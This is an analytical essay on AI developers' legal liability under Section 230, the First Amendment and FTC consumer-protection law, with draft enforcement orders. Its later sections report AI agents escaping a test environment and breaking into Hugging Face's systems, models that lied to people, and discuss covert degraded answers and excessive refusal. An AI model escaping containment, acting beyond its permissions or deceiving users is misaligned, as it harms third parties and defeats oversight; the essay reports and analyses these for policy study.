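A provider can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, at a user's request. It can add that the model treats every request alike and doesn't encourage fraud, as Hartz's test seems to require. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision that protected a social network's automated recommendations because they were neutral about content. TechFreedom argued in 2024 that Section 230 bars liability for users' impersonations unless the developer materially contributed to what made them unlawful. It acknowledged that the answer probably depends on how each system works, particularly whether it augments other people's information as a search engine does.

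The simpler argument is that developers should not have immunity for content their models add. If a fraudster types "write an urgent warning from a bank", the model supplies the invented case number, the deadline and the reassuring tone. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that generative AI is valuable because it creates new content, and argues that the "remix" defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that a false statement did not exist until the chatbot made it.

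The case against immunity is stronger. Courts developed the neutral-tool test for services that display or distribute material their users supplied, and it fits badly when the company's own software wrote the material. Character.AI apparently saw this problem. When a mother sued the company over her son's suicide, it raised several defenses but not Section 230, according to an expert quoted by Fortune (2025).

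Two rulings from March 24, 2026 show where Section 230's protection may end. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California decided both cases, which concerned scammers who advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated text and images for the scammers. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, writing that the scammers may have inspired the language but it was "still the creation of Meta". He dismissed the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 protects text a model copies from a user or a source but not new text it generates.

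*Bouck* is a weak precedent. Seeborg assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind other courts, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note. In June he dismissed the case on another ground, that a federal law restricting securities lawsuits barred the investors' state claims if Meta had helped to write the false statements. That law would not affect an FTC case about fake bank messages. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), published in July by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least early in a case.

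If other courts follow *Bouck*, the defense would vary with what the company did:

| What the company did | How strong the Section 230 defense would be |
|---|---|
| Its chatbot quoted a scam website word for word | Strong, since someone else wrote the text |
| It recommended an ad that a scammer had written | Strong, as in *Suddeth* |
| Its chatbot corrected the spelling in a user's own scam message | Fairly strong, because the lie was already there |
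| Its chatbot wrote a whole scam message from a one-line request | Weak |
| It falsely advertised that its filters stop scams | Almost none |

The last row reflects *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016), a case about fake news sites used to sell products. Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) reports that the Second Circuit found LeadClick had participated in developing the deceptive sites. The court also held that the FTC could pursue LeadClick for its own deception, which Section 230 does not cover.

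The distinction matters for Grok because the same corporate group both hosted and generated images. Section 230 gives X a serious defense for hosting a fake nude that a user made elsewhere, though not necessarily for ignoring a federal duty to remove it. It gives xAI a weak defense for generating one, because Grok added the nudity to a user's photograph of a clothed woman. In Florida's case, Section 230 would protect OpenAI better if ChatGPT had only quoted the pistol's manual than if it had written its own instructions.

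A developer that only releases a model's weights might not meet the first condition for Section 230 immunity, which is being a provider or user of an interactive computer service. The statute defines such a service as one that gives multiple users access to a server, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers aren't using the developer's server. However, causation would be harder to prove against such a developer.

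### When a model's output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits what the government can punish people for saying, and a state can't avoid this limit by calling its lawsuit consumer protection. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, cites federal rulings from California and Hawaii that AI-generated political speech is protected. A cartoonist who uses an image generator to mock a senator therefore has free speech rights that don't depend on the developer's.

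The developer's own rights are less certain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company's choices about which posts to present are expression. The ACLU argues that a developer makes similar choices when it tells a model which subjects to avoid and which sources to trust. But *Moody* didn't settle this for AI, and Justice Barrett expressly raised it as an open question. A federal judge in California has since held that social media algorithms are not protected expression, in a case now on appeal (Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*).

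Instructions for committing a crime can be protected too, depending on the speaker's purpose. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, after a murderer followed its advice. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI would not concede that about ChatGPT. A further problem is that software can carry out actions as well as produce text. The ACLU accepts that the government may regulate AI models when people use them for conduct, such as carrying out a cyberattack or deciding who gets a job.

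The First Amendment does not protect fraud. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, notes that the Supreme Court repeated this in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The First Amendment therefore gives very little protection to a company that lies about its filters or knowingly keeps writing a fraud ring's messages.

### Garcia and the difference between design and content

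The first prominent ruling on chatbots and free speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), she alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist. The companies argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed, saying she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She accepted, however, that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

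Conway also treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. This distinction probably matters more than whether a model's output counts as speech. A state regulates how a company runs its product when it requires age checks, testing before release, or prompt closure of accounts that banks have shown to be fraudulent. But seeking $10,000 for every conversation in which ChatGPT explains why mass shooters become famous punishes content that historians and journalists also need.

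Some safeguards fall in between, such as a rule that ChatGPT must not explain how to operate a pistol to a user who has just asked about casualty numbers. Such a rule depends on what both the user and ChatGPT say. Florida could defend it as a narrow response to signs of planning, while OpenAI would say that the same facts are in the gun's manual. OpenAI could also cite *Chiles*, a counselor's challenge to Colorado's limits on therapy. Sayyed reads the decision as subjecting viewpoint-based limits to rigorous scrutiny even in one-on-one professional conversations, whatever label the state gives the law. On that reading, calling an answer a "defect" would not settle the matter.

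Other courts have avoided the constitutional question. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds, finding that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent (Quinn Emanuel). In July 2026 a Delaware judge left several novel questions open in a suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that the company deliberately built bias against him into its model (Claims Journal, 2026). Warnings like OpenAI's would not help a developer against a claim by a bystander, who never sees them.

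Free speech protections can also limit the remedy. The government may generally require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as how often a filter failed a standard test. It has much less power to make a company take positions on disputed subjects. The ACLU cites two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions against California laws that required internet companies to do so.

A First Amendment defence is therefore most likely to defeat claims that object to information itself, such as Florida's complaint that advice on "mass murder" is readily available. It is much less likely to defeat the state's claims about misleading advertising, missing age checks and rushed testing.

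### The executive order on state AI laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, so it is no defence against the FTC. It matters because most current lawsuits come from states.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to replace the states' differing AI rules with a national policy. An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal state laws. This one gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026). The FTC published its explanation on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

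The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a proposal that the two commissioners approved for public comment. It starts from the claim that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Under the proposal, a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving its customers. Ordinary errors and prominently disclosed steering don't count as deception. However, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough disclosure.

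The FTC's main example of a state law that causes such steering is Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the original act in May 2026, but the FTC objects that companies could still be liable for discrimination by their customers. Suppose an employer buys a tool to rank job applicants, and the developer adjusts the rankings so that older applicants don't do worse as a group. In the FTC's view, the employer expected the most accurate ranking and didn't get it. Complying with Colorado law would not excuse the developer, and Section 5 would override the state law to the extent that they conflict.

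### The critics' replies

Sayyed, a former FTC official, supports parts of the proposal but makes the best case against its theory of preemption. A company deceives people when its product differs from what it led them to expect, not when it chooses one design over another. Colorado's law and Section 5 therefore don't conflict, because a developer can comply with both by adjusting its rankings and telling customers that it does so. Arnold & Porter suggests that state laws can still be an "obstacle" to Section 5 if they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That seems a weak basis for striking down a statute, especially since the FTC says adequate disclosure solves the problem.

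Sayyed also doubts that consumers expect what the FTC says they do. The FTC cites evidence that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them, but this shows they rely on the answers, not that they have any view about how a company trains its model. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" look like the sort of exaggeration the FTC normally ignores.

Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), added that no model is neutral and that only Congress and the courts can decide that federal law preempts a state's. EPIC (2026) argued that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by ignoring state AI laws than by obeying them. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, gives the example of a chatbot promoted for its Catholic outlook, whose Catholic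 answers could lead to a deception charge because its slogan also promises "the truth". It notes that in 2004 the FTC refused to judge whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced".

The comment period ended on July 31, and at the end of August the FTC's entry in the Federal Register still described the statement as a proposal. Even a final policy statement would only describe how the agency intends to enforce the law, and courts would owe little deference to its opinion on preemption.

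### Whether a safety refusal could count as deception

A footnote in the proposal exempts refusals to produce content the First Amendment doesn't protect, as well as limits a developer imposes for cybersecurity. A model can therefore refuse to make child sexual abuse material or write a scam message without risking liability under this theory. But much dangerous information is probably protected speech, including how a pistol works and perhaps many published laboratory methods, so the footnote may not cover a refusal to explain them. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal steers users away from their goals "in the same formal sense" as a hidden political objective.

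An open refusal should still be lawful, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" knows that the model hasn't given its best answer. Hidden measures are legally riskier. Suppose a developer trains its model to answer suspicious questions about pathogens with a protocol that looks complete but omits a crucial step. This might stop a terrorist more effectively than a refusal, since the terrorist would waste months on it, but it would also mislead a graduate student who asked for a good reason. Under the FTC's theory, the developer would need to disclose that its model sometimes does this, though not which questions trigger it.

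The theory could also help the states suing AI companies. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company's motive for steering outputs doesn't matter, even if it is profit. Florida says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations. If so, OpenAI has steered ChatGPT's outputs toward a goal that few users asked for, and Florida could quote the FTC to support its deception claim.

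### General consumer protection statutes

Federal preemption poses little danger to state consumer protection statutes. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, and it does not occupy the whole field of consumer protection, as Tech Policy Press points out. That leaves only direct conflict, and a state law against deceiving consumers can hardly conflict with a federal law that prohibits the same thing. California's SB 53 should also be fairly safe, since it mainly requires large developers to publish more about catastrophic risks.

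A state's demand for a particular safeguard is somewhat more open to legal challenge. If a court ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving certain accurate answers, the company could argue that the order forced it to alter truthful outputs. The state could address that objection by letting ChatGPT tell users when it is withholding something, but OpenAI's free speech argument would be harder to answer.

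Congress could change this by passing a law that expressly preempts state rules on AI, as the White House wants. It had not done so by the end of July 2026, when R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) called for such a law. The proposal from R Street, a free-market think tank, would stop states from regulating how companies design and train models but let them enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. A suit over false advertising could still go ahead under that proposal. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent guardrails would be open to dispute, because the state is using a general statute to regulate how a company develops its models.

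## What liability would require of more capable systems

Section 5 lists no safeguards, so if a claim survives these defenses, individual cases and settlements would have to establish what the developer must do differently. The FTC has spent more than two decades defining adequate computer security this way, with mixed results.

### How settlements came to define reasonable security

When the FTC accuses a company of careless security, the company usually settles and agrees to run a security or privacy program that outsiders check. Snapchat, for example, agreed to a privacy program that an independent professional would monitor for twenty years, as Solove and Hartzog (2014) describe in *The Anatomy of an FTC Privacy and Data Security Consent Order*.

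That order binds only Snapchat, but other companies' lawyers read it as evidence of what the FTC considers adequate. Copying a few terms costs much less than an investigation. Once most of an industry has copied them, the FTC can cite that practice to argue that a company without them is acting unreasonably. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) compares the settlements to common law, which judges build up case by case. It reports that nearly all the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, and that companies used these to guide their own practices.

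A judge has to give reasons, which a higher court can review. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) argued that the FTC's complaints and orders contain no legal analysis from which companies could learn what the law requires, and that companies are under enormous pressure to settle. A company may accept an expensive term just to end an investigation, and the term can then spread to companies for which it makes little sense. The method is also slow. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counted 47 FTC cases on consumer data security in twenty years, or just over two a year, while AI companies release new models every few months.

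For misuse of AI, this process has barely begun. The FTC canceled its order against Rytr. The closest surviving examples are its orders against Aylo and the spyware sellers, and none of those companies offered a general-purpose model.

### LabMD and the order that was too vague

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, fought the FTC instead of settling. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager shared a folder containing a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. In 2008 a security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its help, falsely claiming the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and the next year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

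An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's case, finding no proof that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The Commission reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD, a laboratory that had by then stopped operating, to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD had been negligent and that this was unfair, but it threw out the FTC's order as unenforceable. Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC asking a court to punish LabMD for lacking some safeguard, "x". The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program needs x, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the judge would be unable to tell from the order who was right. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing the company.

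Tjoflat also described an order that might have worked. If the FTC had objected only to the installation of LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

An order to "take reasonable steps to prevent misuse" would have the same defect as the order against LabMD. The LabMD decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but it relies on Supreme Court precedents and a federal rule of procedure that apply nationwide.

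The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection* lists seven from 2019, including those against the credit bureau Equifax and the spyware seller Retina-X. Each new order requires safeguards that address the specific allegations in the complaint, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020). The FTC also became stricter about the outside assessors who check compliance. Its post *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) says assessors must now identify the evidence behind their conclusions, including independent samples and employee interviews, and keep their documents for the FTC. The agency can approve or reject each assessor every two years. The companies agreed to these terms, so the orders gave an appeals court no chance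 to decide whether they are specific enough.

### Orders to delete data and models

The FTC has sometimes gone further and made companies destroy models. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum, accused of misleading its users, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with their photographs. The next year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected from children without proper parental consent. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to delete models developed from shoppers' images.

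A deletion order is easy to understand, so it would probably satisfy the *LabMD* court. But in these cases the company had allegedly collected or used the data improperly, and deletion took away what it had gained. The same reasoning would cover an image generator trained on stolen nude photographs, but not a lawfully trained text model that some users exploit for fraud. Deleting that model would also take it away from every honest user, when closing the fraudsters' accounts might be enough.

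### A draft order for a general-purpose model

Suppose the FTC has won a case against Birch, a hypothetical company that received 600 complaints about fake bank messages and answered them with a form letter. The FTC proved that Birch kept writing messages in a bank's name for accounts that the bank's evidence would have identified as fraudulent. The order should first prohibit that conduct, and it can then require steps that a judge could check.

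| What Birch must do | Cost per year | How someone would check |
|---|---|---|
| **Respond to complaints.** Search the logs within two business days after a bank sends a fraudulent message. Suspend any matching account within 24 hours unless an employee records a lawful explanation. | $60,000 in staff time; a few honest customers lose access for a day or two | Compare the times of complaints, searches and suspensions |
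| **Monitor for misuse.** Review every account that writes in the names of three or more unrelated banks within a week. | $250,000 in staff time; reviewers read some private messages | Compare the automatic counts with the review records |
| **Test before release.** Give each new model 2,000 fraudulent requests and 2,000 similar but lawful ones. Release it only if it fulfills at most 5% of the fraudulent requests and at least 97% of the lawful ones. | $300,000, plus about a week's delay for each model | An outside laboratory writes the requests, keeps them secret and runs the test |
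| **Accept audits.** Give an auditor approved by the FTC access to the relevant records every two years. | $200,000 | The FTC inspects the auditor's working papers |

The four requirements cost $810,000 a year, about as much as 100 victims like the retired teacher would lose. Without the requirement to fulfill lawful requests, Birch could pass the test with a model that refuses to mention banks. Because the order would require Birch to look for misuse, it would also remove the company's incentive to avoid looking.

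A judge wouldn't need an expert to decide whether Birch suspended an account within 24 hours, and the auditor wouldn't have to read every complaint. If Birch received 1,200 complaints in two years and mishandled 24, an auditor who read 200 chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the mishandled complaints.

The release test needs more care, because chance affects the score. A model that fulfills 5% of such requests in the long run would usually score between 4% and 6% on a sample of 2,000. Unless the order limited the number of attempts, Birch could repeat the test until the model passed. The order would also have to define what counts as a new model, since Birch might change the current one every week.

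A specific order would leave some misuse uncovered. Fraudsters might switch from impersonating banks to impersonating tax agencies, and Birch could ignore them without breaking the order. Courts usually let the FTC go somewhat beyond the violation it proved if the extra terms are reasonably related to it, so the order could probably cover other kinds of impersonation, but it could hardly require tests for help with making pathogens. The requests in the release test would also go out of date. The order could let the laboratory replace them using a fixed procedure, but if the FTC wanted a different kind of test, it would have to reopen the order before it could ask a court to punish Birch for lacking one.

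For severe misuse, a 5% limit would be far too weak. Suppose a saboteur asks a model for a way to shut down a water utility's pumps, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. After 20 attempts, the saboteur has a 64% chance of at least one useful answer. If the company suspends the account after three refusals, the chance falls to 14%, which is still much too high for an attack that could hurt thousands of people. The saboteur may also open another account. An order covering a highly capable model would have to require a much lower failure rate, and probably identity checks for anyone who wants to use its most advanced hacking abilities. These checks would burden security researchers, who make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons.

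Texas asked for a simpler arrangement when it sued OpenAI on October 23, 2026. It wants a court-appointed expert to approve the company's new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). An expert could adapt to new risks much faster than a written test could. But without a standard for approval, the decision would rest on the expert's opinion, and OpenAI could object, as LabMD did, that nobody had told it in advance what to do. A court could avoid this problem by specifying the test in its order and having the expert run it.

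### What an order could require for open weights

Most of these requirements would be useless against Dogwood, the hypothetical company that lets anyone download its model's weights and so has no accounts or logs. Even an order to delete the model would affect only Dogwood's own copy, so an order would have to focus on what Dogwood does before the release.

The order could start by requiring a more realistic test, in which an outside team gets $10,000 and two weeks to remove the model's safeguards. The test would then measure how much the altered model helps with specified crimes. Testing the model only as Dogwood built it would reveal little about the risk, because a criminal can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. If refusals are Dogwood's only safeguard, the model would probably fail the test.

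Leaving the most dangerous technical material out of the training data is a better safeguard against some severe risks. This is harder to reverse than a refusal, since someone would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But it would make the model less useful to scientists who work on the same subjects. It would also do almost nothing about fraud, because a model that can write an ordinary business email can write a fake one from a bank.

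Dogwood could also offer the model on its own servers for six months before releasing the weights. It could learn from its logs what people try to do with the model, and correct some problems while it still had control. Researchers and small businesses that need their own copy would have to wait. Dogwood could also require companies that sell access to the model to act on complaints, and withdraw their licenses if they didn't, much as CyberSpy had to drop resellers that broke the rules. But a license won't stop a criminal who downloads the weights.

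An order never to release the weights would be hard to justify except to prevent severe harm. Under the three-part test, the FTC would have to count the loss to every lawful user who needs a private or modified copy. It would also have to consider what criminals can already get, because withholding Dogwood's weights would prevent little harm if an equally capable model can be downloaded elsewhere.

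### When the model acts without a dishonest user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had asked them to. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported incidents of its own.

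A group of states, including Alabama, reacted first. In early August they demanded that OpenAI halt the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it had them under control. On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The states that sued over ChatGPT in mid-October also accused OpenAI of creating models that hacked other companies and lied to people. They say the danger was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Arkansas wants OpenAI to pause its testing of advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT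 safety* (2026).

The FTC had opened its own investigation that summer but did not confirm it until September 30. It sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14 and planned to send more to other AI organizations, according to Curi. In the latest reported step, on October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could mean significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

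The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed against OpenAI on November 16, is the most detailed suit on this subject. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

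These claims avoid the main difficulty in a misuse case, because no user's crime comes between the company and the harm. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so an enforcer doesn't need *Neovi* to connect OpenAI with the break-in, or *Wyndham* to deal with a criminal outsider. Means and instrumentalities liability doesn't apply, because OpenAI didn't give anyone else a tool for deception. The relevant knowledge is OpenAI's knowledge of its own models, not of a particular customer.

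The balance of harm and benefit also favors the states. A fraud filter blocks some honest users, but a better-isolated test environment harms them only if it delays a useful product. The order could also be specific. It might require OpenAI to test hacking abilities only on computers with no internet connection, and to stop a test within minutes of an alarm. This is close to the order on unauthorized programs that the Eleventh Circuit thought it could have enforced against LabMD.

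Injury to consumers is the harder element to prove. The victim was another company, Hugging Face, although the court in *Neovi* also counted businesses among those Qchex had harmed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and that its other public models and datasets were unaffected. Under Section 5, an enforcer would probably have to rely on the danger of further attacks. California can also use its public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights the public shares, so it doesn't depend entirely on finding an injured consumer.

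California's deception claim rests on OpenAI's assurances that it tested models in secure environments and watched them closely. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference is suspicious, but it proves deception only if OpenAI presented the smaller number as complete. The two counts may also use different definitions.

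OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A practice can be unfair even if every competitor does it. But if no laboratory has solved the problem, the state will find it harder to show that an adequate safeguard was available.

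Similar incidents could happen in ordinary use. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find the cheapest hotel, and the agent breaks into a booking system to compare unpublished prices. The customer has done nothing wrong, so a legal claim would again be about the AI company's product. If a thief asks the agent to rob one person and it robs ten, the claim would involve both misuse and loss of control.

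### Whether consumer law fits severe risks

Regulators can bring these cases under existing law. They already have lawyers, subpoenas and a standard broad enough to cover products nobody had imagined when legislators wrote it. The investigations have also informed the public, which learned of the 80 incidents through California's suit. But regulators may not get all the evidence they ask for. California says OpenAI still refuses to provide detailed information about all of the incidents.

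Consumer law usually acts after something has gone wrong. LabMD's file was exposed until 2008, and its case didn't end until 2018. A similar delay would be far too long for AI models, which companies replace within months. The states have moved much faster this time, and California sued four months after the July attack. Courts can also grant temporary injunctions, and a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause injury, even if it hasn't yet. But all these enforcers were responding to an incident that had done fairly little damage. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, there will have been no smaller incident to prompt them to act.

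The word "likely" creates a further problem. Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths. That averages ten deaths a year, far worse than the record of International Harvester's tractors, yet few people would call such an event likely. In *LabMD* the Commission argued that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough, but the Eleventh Circuit doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood when it suspended the order in 2016. The FTC's current caution about AI cases, which DiResta describes, suggests that the agency would hesitate too.

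An enforcer could avoid part of this problem by focusing on smaller failures. After 80 losses of control, another is likely even if a catastrophe isn't, and each break-in costs the victim money to investigate and repair. An order that prevents the next break-in would also make the worst one less likely. This approach works less well for pathogens, because a large accident may happen without a series of small ones first.

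Describing a pandemic as a consumer injury is also strange. The victims would not have been buying anything, and a ruling that everyone harmed by a product is a consumer would turn Section 5 into a general law on accidents. Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* offers a partial reply. If regulators developed the focus on informed shoppers as a policy over four decades, the statute can be read in other ways. A court that wanted a firm limit could require the harm to come from something the company sells, but that rule might exclude OpenAI's tests, which used experimental models.

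Penalties are an unreliable deterrent because the amount depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted the 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million Californians misled about safety, the maximum would be $5 billion. Neither amount is based on the danger involved. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, but a failed experiment may not have earned any. The injunctions are therefore more important than the penalties, at least for a company that can easily pay.

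Politics affects which companies face a case. Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the White House's AI task force. Anthropic has warned investors that it will probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close Senate race when he sued OpenAI. State enforcement is some protection against a president who wants to shield or punish a particular company, and the attorneys general suing or investigating OpenAI come from both parties. But it also lets fifty elected or appointed officials make different demands. A developer can't easily comply if one state requires it to keep logs for a year and another requires it to delete them after a month.

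A company facing so many possible lawsuits may refuse anything that looks risky. That would be a loss to nurses asking about overdoses or programmers testing their own systems, who may never learn why the model refused. The federal test takes that loss into account, and an order can set a minimum for lawful requests, as Birch's does. The danger of excessive refusal is greater in states with the older unfairness test, which can leave out benefits. It is greatest before any case is decided, when lawyers have to guess and nobody sues a company for being too cautious.

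### Comparison with the White House accord

The FTC confirmed its investigation one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report of December 3, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

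An FTC order would give an auditor more authority than the accord does. The agency could reject the auditor, inspect the working papers and seek penalties if the company broke the order. But the agency would first have to win or settle a case, and the order would cover only that company. The accord covers six companies and can address dangers that have not yet injured a consumer.

The accord could also make later cases easier. If five of the six companies adopt a control, the sixth will have trouble arguing that the control is impractical. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor approved its safeguards when the auditor found them inadequate, the FTC or a state can sue the company for deception, even though signing the accord was voluntary.
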